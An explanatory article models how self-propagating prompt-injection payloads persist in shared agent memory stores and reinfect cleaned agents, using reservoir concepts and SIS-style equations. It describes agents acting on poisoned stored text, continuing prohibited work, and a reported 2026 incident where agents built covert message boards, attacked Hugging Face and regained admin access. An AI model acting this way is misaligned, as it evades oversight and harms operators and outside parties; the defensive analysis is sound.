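# Shared memory stores as reservoirs that reinfect cleaned language-model agents

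## What a reservoir is and how agents are infected from one

In epidemiology, a reservoir is a place where a pathogen persists and from which it spreads to the people or animals someone wants to protect. Contaminated water and soil are common examples. Groups of agents, which are programs built on large language models, can also have reservoirs. Many agents read from and write to shared databases, and a text that causes one agent to copy it into a database can reach every other agent that reads that database. Resetting an agent removes the text from that agent but not from the database.

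Suppose a company runs 100 agents to answer customer-support tickets. Each agent starts a ticket by looking up notes on similar tickets and finishes by adding its own note. On Monday, one agent opens an outside message containing a self-propagating instruction, follows it, and copies it into its note. An engineer notices the odd behaviour, ends the session, deletes the agent's private files and restarts it from its original configuration. On Tuesday, the agent gets a similar ticket, reads Monday's note and is reinfected, although nobody outside the company has sent the instruction again. If the ticket had gone to a different agent, the note would have infected that agent instead, even though the two agents had never exchanged a message.

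### How stored text comes to act as an instruction

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Its context window is the text it can take in at one step, up to a maximum length. The window typically holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier output and any results from its tools. An agent is a language model that uses tools to act, such as by sending messages or editing files, and reads stored text as part of its work.

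The model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed while it works, so a session leaves no trace in them. Developers who want an agent to remember something therefore save it as text and put it back into the context window later. Notes, summaries and records that are kept after a session ends are called persistent memory. Some of this memory is private to one agent. The rest is in a shared store, which is any database, memory bank, folder or message board that several agents read and at least one can write to.

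A store soon outgrows the window, so software must choose which items to bring in, a step called retrieval. The software commonly turns each stored item and the current task into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then copies the items that most closely match the task into the window. An item can therefore go unused for months until a task resembles it, while an item on an everyday subject may reach dozens of agents in a morning. How fast a store infects agents depends on both how many bad items it holds and what the agents are working on.

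Once retrieved, a note becomes text in the model's context window. Developers can label it as reference material, and training can make the model less likely to obey it. But the model processes labelled text by the same mechanism as all other text, and nothing enforces the label the way a processor can block the execution of memory reserved for data. Security researchers call this weakness prompt injection. A note from the agent's own database may well be more dangerous than an email from a stranger, because the agent has standing instructions to rely on the database.

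A payload is text that makes an agent that reads it both act on it and pass it on, either directly to another agent or into a store. Much injected text does harm once and doesn't spread. A poisoned entry is an item in a shared store that carries the payload. Cleaning removes the payload from a single agent, including its context and private memory, while a purge removes poisoned entries from the shared store. The engineer in the example cleaned the agent thoroughly but didn't purge the store.

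### What counts as a reservoir

The word "reservoir" entered medicine around 1900, according to *Rethinking the words hotspot reservoir and pristine*, and epidemiologists still disagree about what it covers. The usual reference, *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (Haydon, Cleaveland, Taylor and colleagues, 2002), defines a reservoir as any set of linked populations or environments that can maintain a pathogen permanently and that passes it on to a target population, meaning the one somebody has decided to protect. Its example is a strain of rabies that appears to persist in the spotted hyenas of the Serengeti with no sign of disease in any other species. Because the definition requires a target, those hyenas are not a reservoir unless someone finds the strain causing disease elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a poisoned database can be a reservoir for the support agents that search it but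 not for the accounting agents that have no access.

Sources disagree on whether an environment can be a reservoir. Ashford (2003), in *When Is a Reservoir Not a Reservoir?*, quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s medical definition, which covers only a "population", and Hallmaier-Wacker, Munster and Knauf (2017), in *Disease reservoirs*, also base their criteria on host populations. But CDC's *Principles of Epidemiology*, a training text from the US public health agency, lists plants, soil and water as reservoirs for some infectious agents. *Microbial niches at the One Health interface* defines a reservoir more broadly still, as any environment, organism or substance that harbours a pathogen and lets it persist.

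What the pathogen does in a place matters more to the dispute than whether the place is alive. San José State University's *Infectious Disease Terms* requires that the pathogen live and multiply in its reservoir, and excludes a "temporary resting place". Soil qualifies for the fungi that cause histoplasmosis, because they grow in it. A plain database might not qualify, because a poisoned entry doesn't multiply there. Some stores do multiply their contents, for instance when software summarises old notes into new ones and carries the payload into them.

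Still, this is a weak reason to leave databases out. Multiplication matters in biology largely because most pathogens die off outside a host, so a population that does not reproduce soon disappears. A database record does not decay, so unless someone deletes it or the software gives it an expiry date, it stays as infectious as on the first day and meets the requirement of permanent maintenance without multiplying. How long infectious material lasts can matter a great deal even when it does decay. *Parallels in Amphibian and Bat Declines from Pathogenic Fungi* reports that in mathematical models of chytridiomycosis, a fungal disease of amphibians, the host species is more likely to die out when spores survive for long in the environment.

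The reservoir is harder to identify when notes expire. If every note disappears after a week and engineers clean every infected agent within a few days, neither the notes nor the agents can keep the payload going alone. Together they might, if infected agents write new notes before the old ones expire. Haydon and colleagues recognize that two populations, each too small to maintain a pathogen, can maintain it jointly, and that the target population can itself belong to the reservoir. Strictly, then, the reservoir would be the notes and the agents together. For someone running a clean-up, it is more convenient to use the term loosely, for a place outside the agents where the payload persists and from which clean agents become infected. Such a place has to outlast the cleaning of the agents, but it doesn't have to last forever.

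Besides persistence, Hallmaier-Wacker and colleagues require a feasible route of transmission. They describe a population without one as having only the potential to be a reservoir. A backup copy of a poisoned database is in this position. No agent reads it, so it infects none until an administrator restores it.

The reservoir may also differ from the immediate source of an infection. The CDC text gives the example of botulism, whose bacterium has its reservoir in soil, although most people who fall ill caught it from badly canned food. Similarly, an agent might search the poisoned database, compile a briefing and send it to ten other agents. The briefing is the source of those ten infections, but deleting it would leave the database able to produce another. Ashford compares such go-betweens to the pipes that lead out of a water reservoir and would not count them as part of it. Haydon and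 colleagues would, since most of the infections in the target may come through them. For example, foot-and-mouth virus persists in African buffalo, but impala may be an important source for cattle. Whether the briefings count as part of the reservoir matters little, as long as the engineer knows that stopping them does not clean the database.

### Counting infected agents

To judge whether cleaning can succeed, we have to compare how fast agents become infected with how fast engineers clean them. Epidemiologists make this comparison by dividing the population into compartments. S is the share that is healthy and susceptible, I is the share that is infected, and R, which only some models include, is the share that has recovered and is temporarily protected.

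In the SIS model, a recovered individual goes straight back to S. Pereira (2025), in *Epidemics models in Networks*, builds it from simple assumptions: infection needs a meeting between an infected and a susceptible individual, infected individuals recover at a steady rate, and the population stays the same size. With β for the rate at which one infected agent directly infects others when all of them are clean, and γ for the rate at which infected agents get cleaned, the infected share changes as

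dI/dt = βSI − γI, with S = 1 − I.

An infected agent stays infected for 1/γ days on average and infects β others per day at the start of an outbreak. It therefore causes an average of β/γ new infections among clean agents before someone cleans it. This average is the reproduction number, R0. (Pereira writes β/γ as r0 and uses R0 for a number that also reflects which agents are in contact with each other. The two are equal when every agent is equally likely to contact every other.) If R0 is below 1, the infection dies out. If R0 is above 1, setting dI/dt to zero gives a lasting infected share of 1 − 1/R0.

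Suppose the invented company has no shared database for now, so agents pass the payload on only by messaging each other. The rates here are made up. An infected agent among clean ones infects three others every ten days, so β is 0.3 per day. Engineers find and clean an infected agent after two days on average, so γ is 0.5 per day and R0 is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. At these rates, ten infected agents fall to fewer than one, on average, in about eleven days.

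If the engineers take five days to clean each agent, γ falls to 0.2, R0 rises to 1.5, and the infected share settles at 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. About 33 of the 100 agents are then infected at any time. The engineers clean six or seven agents a day while the payload infects just as many, and this can go on indefinitely. The infection persists if cleaning takes longer than 1/0.3, or roughly 3.3 days per agent, and dies out if cleaning is faster.

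These are averages, and chance matters while few agents are infected. If infections and cleanings happen at random at the slower team's rates, an outbreak that starts from one infected agent still dies out early with probability 1/R0, or about two times in three. The equation also assumes that any agent can message any other, which few real systems allow.

SIS is the natural default for agents because an agent gains no immunity from a reset, unlike a person who recovers from measles. Restarting an agent from its original configuration loads the same model, standing instructions and tools, so whatever made it follow the payload the first time is still there. And since a company's agents often run on copies of one model, a text that works on one of them will probably work on many.

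If recovery did bring lasting immunity, the right model would be SIR, in which the recovered stay in R. There the epidemic always ends, as Pereira shows. Between the two lies the SIRS model, in which protection lasts for a while and then lapses:

dS/dt = −βSI + ωR

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI − ωR

Here ω is the rate at which agents lose protection, so protection lasts 1/ω on average. The model reduces to SIS when ω is very large and to SIR when ω = 0. An agent belongs in R only if someone added a defence when cleaning it, such as a filter that recognises this particular payload. It returns to S when that defence stops working, perhaps because the payload has come back in different words.

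Researchers have used the SIS scheme for computer viruses since the early 1990s, when Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White at IBM began publishing models in which a cleaned machine rejoins the pool of uninfected ones (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995, *Computer Viruses*). *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) found that only a small fraction of known viruses ever turned up in real incidents, partly because many fell below the epidemic threshold.

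The models that White and colleagues summarise contain only machines, each of them infected or not. The same paper describes in words how a virus could spread to files on a shared server and from there to other computers that use it, but the SIS equation above has no term for this route. In that equation every new infection requires an infected agent, so once I reaches zero it stays there. With a shared database, all 100 agents can be clean on Monday night and the poisoned note can still infect one when Tuesday's ticket comes in. Each infected agent may then write more notes before an engineer cleans it. The R0 of 0.6 for the team that cleans in two days includes only infections spread by message.

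Haydon and colleagues distinguish control measures that act within the target population, on the route between source and target, or inside the reservoir. Cleaning agents is a measure of the first kind, which they say has the great advantage of requiring no knowledge of the reservoir. An engineer who can end an outbreak this way doesn't need to search the databases. Whether cleaning agents one by one can work while the store stays contaminated depends on how often agents read the store, how often infected agents write to it, and how long the entries last.

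## Finding the stores that can reinfect a cleaned agent

The support-ticket example involved one database, but a company's agents may write to dozens of places, some of which connect agents that nobody meant to connect. To find the stores that can reinfect a cleaned agent, an engineer lists every place the agents can write to, notes which agents read each one, and checks what happens to the text there after the agent that wrote it is cleaned.

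The list of stores should include every place agents can write to, whatever its official purpose. Tool permissions are a good start because they show which databases, folders, calendars and code repositories an agent can change. Activity logs then show where agents have actually written. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, warns that agents in separate containers (software environments that each have their own files) may still share networks, working folders, login credentials, caches and outside websites that they can edit. The list of each store's readers should include agents that search it only occasionally and programs that copy from it into somewhere else, such as a nightly job that condenses the day's tickets into a summary.

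Three questions then pick out the reservoirs:

1. Survival: does text written there outlast a reset of the agent that wrote it?
2. Reading: do clean agents take in that text during ordinary work?
3. Copying: does software copy the text inside the store with no infected agent involved, by summarising, re-indexing, replication or restoring a backup?

If text in a place outlasts the agent that wrote it, the place is a reservoir for any clean agents that read it. A live connection between two agents usually doesn't qualify, because resetting the sender ends the transmission, so it counts as direct infection. A place where text survives but no clean agent reads it, like the backup copy described earlier, is only a potential reservoir. Copying determines how many places a purge has to reach and whether poisoned entries can increase while every agent is clean. Measuring survival, reading and copying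 gives the rates at which entries disappear, infect readers and multiply.

An engineer can settle much of this by experiment. Wu and colleagues recommend writing a fresh marker in one run and checking whether another run can read it, both during the first run and after it ends. To cover all three questions, the engineer could write a harmless marker through one agent, reset that agent, and check whether other agents retrieve the marker over a normal week. The engineer could then delete the original entry and search for copies after the next summary or restored backup. Finding no copies is weak evidence, though, because summarising software may drop a meaningless string but keep an instruction that looks important.

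### Five kinds of store, and private memory

The table gives typical answers. Settings can change any of them.

| Place | Survival | Reading | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval database | Yes, until deletion or expiry | When a task resembles the entry | Common: indexes, replicas, backups |
| Shared memory bank | Yes | Often at the start of every session | Common: software merges old entries |
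| Workspace files | Only if the folder outlives the run | When a later agent gets the same folder | Through version history and templates |
| Shared documents | Yes | When a user asks an agent to open one | Through synced copies and backups |
| Message board | Yes, unless posts expire | When agents check the board | Through digests and mirrors |
| Private memory | Yes, if the reset leaves it in place | By its owner only | Sometimes, into the owner's own summaries |

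The company's ticket notes are in a retrieval database, so a week without reinfection is weak evidence that a note on a rarely used product is clean. The search index often holds its own copy of each text, so a note that an engineer deletes from the database may still turn up in searches. If the engineer deletes only the indexed copy, the next rebuild of the index restores the note from the database.

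A shared memory bank holds facts, preferences and lessons that many agents save and load. Some systems load the same entries into every session, whatever the task, so one poisoned entry reaches every agent that starts. Summaries can also keep a payload in the store after the original entry expires. Suppose entries expire after seven days and a program condenses each week's entries into one new entry. If the payload gets into the summary, it lasts another seven days, and each later summary can copy it again, so it can stay in the store indefinitely. A search for the original wording may also miss the summary. The program that writes the summary may be a language model, but if it has no tools and only returns text for the software to save, its work counts as copying inside the store.

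Workspace files can reinfect the next agent if it doesn't get a fresh folder. Coding agents that work on one project usually don't, because their job is to change the project's existing files. Version history keeps deleted text, and rolling a project back to last week's version can restore it. A saved template is worse, because if an administrator makes one from a contaminated folder, every agent launched from it starts with the poisoned file.

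Shared documents reach agents through people. An assistant opens a report because its user asked for a summary, so how often agents read the report depends on how often people make such requests. Anyone who emails the report also creates an untracked copy. On a message board, exposure depends on how far back new agents read. If they load only the latest fifty posts, they won't see an older payload unless an infected agent reposts it or an automatic digest quotes it.

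### Private memories and what connects them

A private memory can reinfect only the agent that uses it, so clearing it is part of cleaning that agent. But if software copies the memory into other agents, for instance when a company creates new agents by cloning an old one, the memory belongs on the list of shared stores.

Private memories can still take part in an outbreak if the agents share something else, such as documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), by researchers at the University of Cambridge, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and other institutions, tested this in 36 simulated workplaces and social groups of 3 to 12 people. Each person had an assistant with a memory that no other assistant could read. The assistants couldn't message each other, and they read or wrote documents only when their users asked. The researchers planted a payload in one document, and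 a language model judged which memories and later documents carried it.

The payload spread with all four models in the main experiments. On average, 32% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna came to hold both the attacker's goal and enough of the instructions to pass it on, compared with 37% for Kimi-K2.6, 71% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 73% for GPT-OSS-120B. A clean assistant that read a contaminated document adopted the attacker's goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were contaminated, and this limited the spread more than the assistants' resistance did.

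Larger simulations, with 30 assistants and up to 60 time steps, showed how long a document can stay infectious. In one run, a single document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 steps and accounted, directly or indirectly, for 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another, the first assistant to read a planted document never took up the goal, but three later readers did. Those three and the assistants infected downstream of them made up 25 of that run's 28 infections. Elsewhere, a chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants because its documents were still in circulation.

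Judged by the three questions, the exchanged documents were the reservoir and the assistants' memories were not. *Share-Borne AI Virus* concludes that resetting an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, since the next contaminated document could infect it again. The paper infers this from how long the documents kept infecting new readers. Its runs followed assistants as they became infected but did not test what happened after cleaning.

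The size of these outbreaks is less informative than the persistence of the documents. In the main experiments, an outside service controlled by the attacker put a complete copy of the payload into each new document, which prevented much of the loss that copying would otherwise cause. When the researchers tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the service, 21% of assistants became fully infected. Assistants that already held the payload left it out of about a third of the documents they wrote at the first step of a chain, and about two thirds at the next two. The sharing patterns were also artificial, and the researchers designed the large simulations so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach every assistant. Regardless of these conditions, an existing contaminated document stays as it is until somebody edits or deletes it.

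Some memories look private but belong to an agent that serves many people. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites two studies of this. *MURMUR* (Patlan and colleagues, 2025) studied poisoning across users who work with the same agent and its persistent state. *No attacker needed* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied unintended contamination between users. If a service opens a separate session for each user and every session loads the same saved state, each session can be clean or infected independently of the others. For a clean-up, the sessions are therefore separate agents and the saved state is a shared store. Resetting one user's session does not remove an infected entry from the saved state, so another user's session can still load it.

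Accidental contamination can travel by the same route as a payload, even if the stray text does nothing to make agents pass it on. If one customer's preferences turn up in another customer's session, the engineer has learned that the two sessions share a store without waiting for an attack.

### Connections between agents that should be separate

Wu and colleagues looked for connections of this kind in public software for testing agents, where each agent is supposed to work on its own task without contact with the others. They examined 14 deployment cases across 15 code repositories, covering agents that write code, use browsers, operate desktops and phones, or call business software. For most of these cases they read the code and documentation, and they also ran five tests on their own machines.

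One test used mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that can run each task in its own container. The researchers started two containers with the default settings, made a marker available in one, and read it from the other. Three fresh markers arrived unchanged. The text must have crossed between the containers, because the receiver held no copy and an attempt to read before sending had failed. Switching off the receiver's network blocked the transfer but still let the container run commands. Harbor, another testing framework, gives each project a separate network by default, and a similar attempt there timed out. A third framework, Inspect, switches off networking in the container settings it generates, according to its source code.

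The mini-SWE-agent result relied on a live connection. Stopping the first container would have ended access to the marker, so this route does not meet the survival condition and would count towards direct infection. Other cases in the audit are closer to reservoirs. WebArena provides simulated websites for browser agents, and in one common setup, agents with separate browser sessions share the same underlying applications and accounts. Wu and colleagues inferred from the source code that an object one agent saves there could reach another even if their runs never overlap. They did not test this, and the software's scheduling rules reduce the chance of interference. They did reproduce a collision in the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, where one attempt at a task could overwrite files from another because both used the same workspace. By contrast, the retail tasks in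 the τ-bench benchmark load new data for every trial, so nothing written in one trial survives into the next.

The audit doesn't show how common such connections are, because the researchers chose the cases deliberately rather than at random. No language model took part in the tests, and the researchers supplied the address that the receiving container needed, so it is still unknown whether an agent would find the route unaided or act on what arrived.

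Another experiment in the same paper bears on the second point. Wu and colleagues gave agents a record of another agent's unfinished, prohibited work in 20 simulated tasks and told them to continue. Across the four models tested in the main format, agents carried out the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of tasks, compared with 0% to 5% during normal work. Each model's rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked it directly for the prohibited action. Each model attempted each task only once under each condition. The record also appeared immediately before the agent's own turn, where it was more prominent than a note among several search results would be, so the percentages may overstate how often an agent would act on a poisoned entry retrieved from a database.

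Wu and colleagues combine these findings into an epidemic account with three processes. An agent departs from its instructions without outside prompting, which they call accidental mutation. Other agents receive its text and adopt the same behaviour, which is contagion. Recovery follows when an agent corrects itself or an operator resets it, and a reset agent can become infected again. In the simplest version, with identical agents, the reproduction number is

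R0 = λq/γ,

where λ is the rate at which one infected session passes text to others, q is the probability that a recipient adopts the behaviour, and γ is the rate of recovery or containment. The product λq does the work of β in the SIS model. Wu and colleagues did not measure λ or γ, so the paper offers no estimate of R0 for any real group of agents.

Mutation can contaminate a purged store again without an attacker. If each decision has a small, independent probability p of starting the unwanted behaviour, the chance of at least one start in M decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. For example, if p were one in 100,000, the chance over 10,000 decisions would be nearly 10%.

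The formula for R0, like the SIS equation, has no term for stored text. It includes only the infections a session passes on before it recovers or someone resets it. Wu and colleagues say that persistent objects can add to the contacts between sessions, but their model has no separate quantity for how long an entry lasts. It would therefore overstate how many infections a fast reset prevents, because a stored note can still cause some of them afterward.

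### The 2026 message boards and the public wiki

OpenAI's own agents provided a large real-world case in 2026. OpenAI says it intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. A list of officially shared stores would therefore have been short, but many of the agents could write to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) recounts that an agent left a note there on May 12 asking for a file it couldn't find. Other agents began discovering such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

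OpenAI noticed the board but did not at first treat it as a reservoir. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert saw that agents in an evaluation were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had brought the service down, OpenAI took the compromised installation offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but its incident response leaders did not yet appreciate the board's significance. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents set up a new board on July 8.

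In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the new board on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. More than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours of the first message. By July 13, about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators also note that an agent's messages on the board would have survived a container reset, which would have returned the agent's memory to an earlier state.

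It is harder to judge whether earlier agents' messages drew in later ones. Many participants came from batches of agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11, two or three days after the board began, and those that arrived once the attack was under way joined it very quickly. However, agents from the start of the board were still active, so newcomers could exchange messages with them as well as read old posts. The agents that went looking for help had also usually been given impossible tasks and were already searching for a way to cheat, so they might have behaved similarly without the board. Wijk and colleagues' data cover only agents that used the board at some point, out of tens of thousands launched, which makes it impossible to calculate how often an agent that could have read it was drawn in.

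Clearer evidence comes from July 19, when agents in a separate evaluation, running a different OpenAI model, found technical material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders stopped the evaluation and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The incident shows that stored text can pass a capability between agents running different models. It does not show that the text could turn an agent away from ordinary work, because these agents, like the earlier ones, were in an evaluation environment and pursuing access.

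A search for stores would miss a habit that a model learned in training, and the board of July 8 may be an example. OpenAI reports that the agents behind it ran on a research model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. Training changes a model's parameters, so the model may have kept the habit of leaving notes after the old installation went offline. The timing alone can't establish this, because agents facing impossible tasks might have invented a board again anyway. If training did teach the habit, neither restarting an agent from the same model nor purging the stores would remove it.

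Agents also used a store outside OpenAI's control. Wu and colleagues report that a reconstruction from the revision history of DSEWiki, a public German programming wiki, found about 18,000 posts by agents that described themselves as OpenAI systems. The posts included answers to tasks and ways around restrictions, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a shared message board. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) gives a similar count in a summary that it labels as AI-generated. The number of posts doesn't show how many agents read them, or whether any agent joined because of what it read.

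An outside site like this belongs on the list if agents can write to it and later agents can open it. The company can block its own agents from the site, but it needs the site's operator to delete the text. Even after deletion, the text may remain readable in the page history, as it did for the people who reconstructed the DSEWiki posts.

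## Calculating whether cleaning agents can end the outbreak

Adding a store to the SIS model requires a second equation, because poisoned entries appear and disappear at their own rates. An engineer can use the two equations to work out how quickly agents need cleaning for the outbreak to end, and whether any cleaning rate would be high enough.

### One equation for agents and one for entries

Suppose N agents use one shared store. At a given moment I agents are infected, N − I are clean, and the store holds E poisoned entries. (I is a number of agents here, not a share as in the SIS equation.) These numbers change as

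dI/dt = (βI/N + bE)(N − I) − γI

dE/dt = aI + ρE − ξE

The term βI/N is the rate at which messages from infected agents infect each clean agent. β is defined as before, but per hour, and each infected agent spreads its messages evenly over the group. The store adds bE to this rate, where b is the rate at which one poisoned entry infects one clean agent. Multiplying the sum by N − I, the number of clean agents, gives the total new infections per hour. Engineers clean γI agents per hour.

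In the second equation, each infected agent writes poisoned entries at rate *a* per hour. Software inside the store copies each entry at rate ρ, and each entry leaves the store through deletion or expiry at rate ξ. If entries last 30 days on average, ξ is 1/30 per day.

Two of these rates each combine two quantities that an engineer would measure separately. The rate b depends on how often a search returns the entry and how often an agent acts on the entry after reading it. The rate a depends on how often an infected agent writes to the store and how often the payload survives in what it writes.

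The equations are adapted from a model of waterborne disease in *Multiple Transmission Pathways and Disease Dynamics in a Waterborne Pathogen Model* (Tien and Earn, 2010). The model covers diseases such as cholera, which people catch both from each other and from water that infected people have contaminated. Its pathogen decays in the water but doesn't multiply there, so the copying term ρE is an addition. Recovered people in the model are also immune, as in the SIR model.

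Later work on SIS models with a shared resource is closer to the case of agents. Janson, Gracy and colleagues (2020), in *Networked Multi-Virus Spread with a Shared Resource*, studied several viruses spreading among groups of people who all use one resource. With one virus and one evenly mixed group, their equations are the two above without copying. Paré, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Layer SIS Model with an Infrastructure Network*, allowed several resources with flows between them. They also proved that every outbreak, however large, dies out under one set of conditions and settles at the same lasting level under another. A calculation for small outbreaks can't show this by itself. For one group and one store, the reproduction number determines which outcome occurs.

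### The reproduction number with a store

To find R0, we start with one infected agent among N clean ones and an empty store. The agent stays infected for 1/γ hours on average. In that time it infects β/γ others directly and writes a/γ poisoned entries.

Each entry lasts 1/ξ hours on average and produces ρ/ξ copies, which produce copies in turn. If ρ is smaller than ξ, the series adds up, and an entry and all its copies together spend 1/(ξ − ρ) hours in the store. In each of those hours they infect bN agents, as long as nearly all agents are clean. Multiplying the steps and adding the direct infections gives

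R0 = β/γ + abN/(γ(ξ − ρ)).

Requiring R0 to be below 1 and solving for γ gives the condition on cleaning:

γ > β + abN/(ξ − ρ).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the cleaning rate has to exceed. Without a store it would be β alone.

An outbreak can last even if neither route could sustain it alone, because the two routes add up. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging infectious disease models to interpret randomized controlled trials*, found what may be a real case. They fitted an SIS model with a shared environment to a trial of water, sanitation and hygiene measures among 17,187 people in Bangladesh. They estimated R0 at 1.10, of which water contributed 0.42, contaminated objects 0.20 and all other routes 0.48. In the model, that value leaves about 9.5% of people ill with diarrhoea at any time if nobody intervenes. The split between routes is very uncertain, though.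 The plausible range for water alone was 0.03 to 0.97.

### An illustration with 50 agents

The following illustration has 50 agents and one store, and measures time in hours. All its rates are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Agents using the store | 50 |
| β | Direct infections per infected agent | 0.1 per hour |
| a | New poisoned entries per infected agent | 0.05 per hour |
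| b | Infections per clean agent per poisoned entry | 0.0005 per hour |
| γ | Cleaning rate | 0.5 per hour (2 hours on average) |
| ξ | Removal rate of entries | 1/720 per hour (30 days on average) |
| ρ | Copying rate inside the store | 0 |

An infected agent infects an average of 0.2 others directly before an engineer cleans it. It also writes an average of 0.1 poisoned entries, so most infected agents leave nothing in the store. But each entry stays within reach of 50 agents for 720 hours. At a rate of 0.0005 infections per agent per hour, it infects 0.0005 × 50 × 720 = 18 of them. The store therefore adds 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 infections per infected agent, and R0 is 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.

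Setting both equations to zero gives the lasting level, with N(1 − 1/R0) infected agents, as in the SIS model, and aI/(ξ − ρ) poisoned entries. In the illustration, that is 25 agents and 900 entries. At this level, engineers clean 12.5 agents an hour, or 300 a day, and just as many become infected. Messages cause 1.25 infections an hour and the store causes 11.25. Without the store, R0 would be 0.2 and the engineers' current effort would end the outbreak.

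Paré and colleagues proved a general version of this comparison. When an infection lasts, a shared resource raises the infected share of at least one group and lowers it in none. They also asked when an observer could work out how contaminated a resource is from infections alone. In the illustration, 12.5 new infections an hour among 25 clean agents means each clean agent faces a rate of 0.5 per hour. Messages account for 0.05 of that, leaving 0.45 for the store, and dividing by b gives 900 entries. The method needs good values for β and b, and any error in b directly changes the estimate.

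### Two ways to count, with the same threshold

Some published formulas give a different R0 for the same illustration. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (Caiza, Qin and Paré, 2026) studies groups of people linked to a network of resources. If all groups face the same total pressure from people and the same total pressure from resources, and the same is true of all resources, R0 comes from a two-by-two matrix of how strongly people infect people, people contaminate resources, resources infect people, and resources contaminate each other. For the illustration, this method gives about 1.45 instead of 2.

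The difference comes from what counts as a generation. The path from an infected agent through the store to another infected agent is one generation if only agents are counted, and two if poisoned entries are counted as well. With the second method, the store route alone would multiply infections by 1.8 over two generations, or by √1.8 ≈ 1.34 in each. Direct contact raises the multiplier per generation to 1.45.

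Both numbers cross 1 at the same cleaning rate, so either can be used to tell whether the outbreak will last, but they give different estimates of how much control is needed to end it. In the simplest models, an infection dies out if control prevents more than a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of transmission. An engineer who put 1.45 into that formula would shorten the average infection by about 31%, from 2 hours to 1.38. The outbreak would continue, because ending it requires a 50% reduction.

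Caiza and colleagues are more interested in local reproduction numbers, one for each group and each resource. The overall R0 always lies between the smallest and the largest of them, so if every local number is below 1, the outbreak must die out and nobody has to calculate the overall R0. But an overall R0 below 1 doesn't guarantee that every local number is below 1. In a simulation with 60 groups and 20 resources, where recovery gave lasting immunity, the overall R0 fell to 1 well before all the local numbers had. Infection was still growing in some places while it declined overall. For a company, this means that total infections can fall while one team's store is still getting worse.

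### When cleaning is enough

How long entries last mainly determines whether engineers can clean agents fast enough to end the outbreak. The table varies only this lifetime and holds the other invented rates constant.

| Average life of an entry | R0 if cleaning takes 2 hours | Average cleaning time must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.26 | 7.7 hours |
| 7 days | 0.62 | 3.2 hours |
| 30 days | 2.0 | 1 hour |
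| 1 year | 22.1 | 5.4 minutes |
| No expiry | No limit | No time is short enough |

If entries last a day or a week, engineers who take two hours to clean each agent will end the outbreak without changing the store, although poisoned entries will remain there until they expire.

If notes last 30 days, it is less clear whether cleaning agents can end the outbreak. The cleaning time starts at infection, so it includes the time before anyone notices a problem. A reset may take seconds, but an agent that adds one bad note to the store could go unnoticed all day. The company could restart every agent on a schedule, so that it doesn't have to detect infections. If restarts come every T hours and infections are equally likely at any time between them, an infected agent waits T/2 hours on average. Restarting agents slightly more often than every two hours would then bring R0 below 1, provided each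 restart also clears the agent's private memory.

If entries last a year, cleaning would end the outbreak only if agents restarted about every eleven minutes, which is probably impractical. Many of their tasks may take longer than that, and the company would have to give up most of the agents' useful work.

If entries never expire, no cleaning rate is enough, because the required rate contains 1/(ξ − ρ), which grows without limit as ξ − ρ approaches zero. The same happens if entries expire but software copies them at least as fast (ρ ≥ ξ). For example, if each of the weekly summaries described earlier lasts a week and always carries the payload into the next one, ρ and ξ are both one seventh per day. If the payload survives only four summaries in five, ρ is 0.8/7, and an entry with its successors lasts 35 days on average instead of 7.

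Cleaning agents quickly may still be worthwhile when it can't end the outbreak. In the illustration, a single permanent entry infects one agent every 40 hours. If engineers cleaned each agent within a minute, almost none would be infected at any moment, and new poisoned entries would be very rare. A company might tolerate this for years. But it would have to keep cleaning at that speed, because if cleaning took two hours per agent, the number of permanent entries would double about every nine days.

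An R0 below 1 also doesn't rule out infections from entries that infected agents didn't write. If agents can read a store but not write to it, a is zero and the store adds nothing to R0. But entries that an attacker put there will keep infecting agents until someone removes them. If the attacker keeps adding new ones, infections will continue whatever the value of R0.

### Slow outbreaks

This outbreak grows slowly even though its R0 is 2. According to the equations, infections double about every 17 days while few agents are infected. If agents infected each other only by message, with the same R0 and cleaning rate, infections would double every 1.4 hours. Tien and Earn proved that in their model, for a given R0 above 1, an outbreak grows more slowly when a larger share of transmission goes through the water. The equations for agents are the same early in an outbreak, because immunity hardly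 matters while almost everyone is susceptible.

This makes it easy to underestimate R0. Tien and Earn showed that fitting a model without water to the observed growth of an outbreak gives too low a value if water contributes to transmission. In the illustration, with a doubling time of 17 days and a cleaning time of two hours, the plain SIS model gives an R0 of 1.003. An engineer would conclude from this that cleaning 1% faster would end the outbreak, when it has to be twice as fast.

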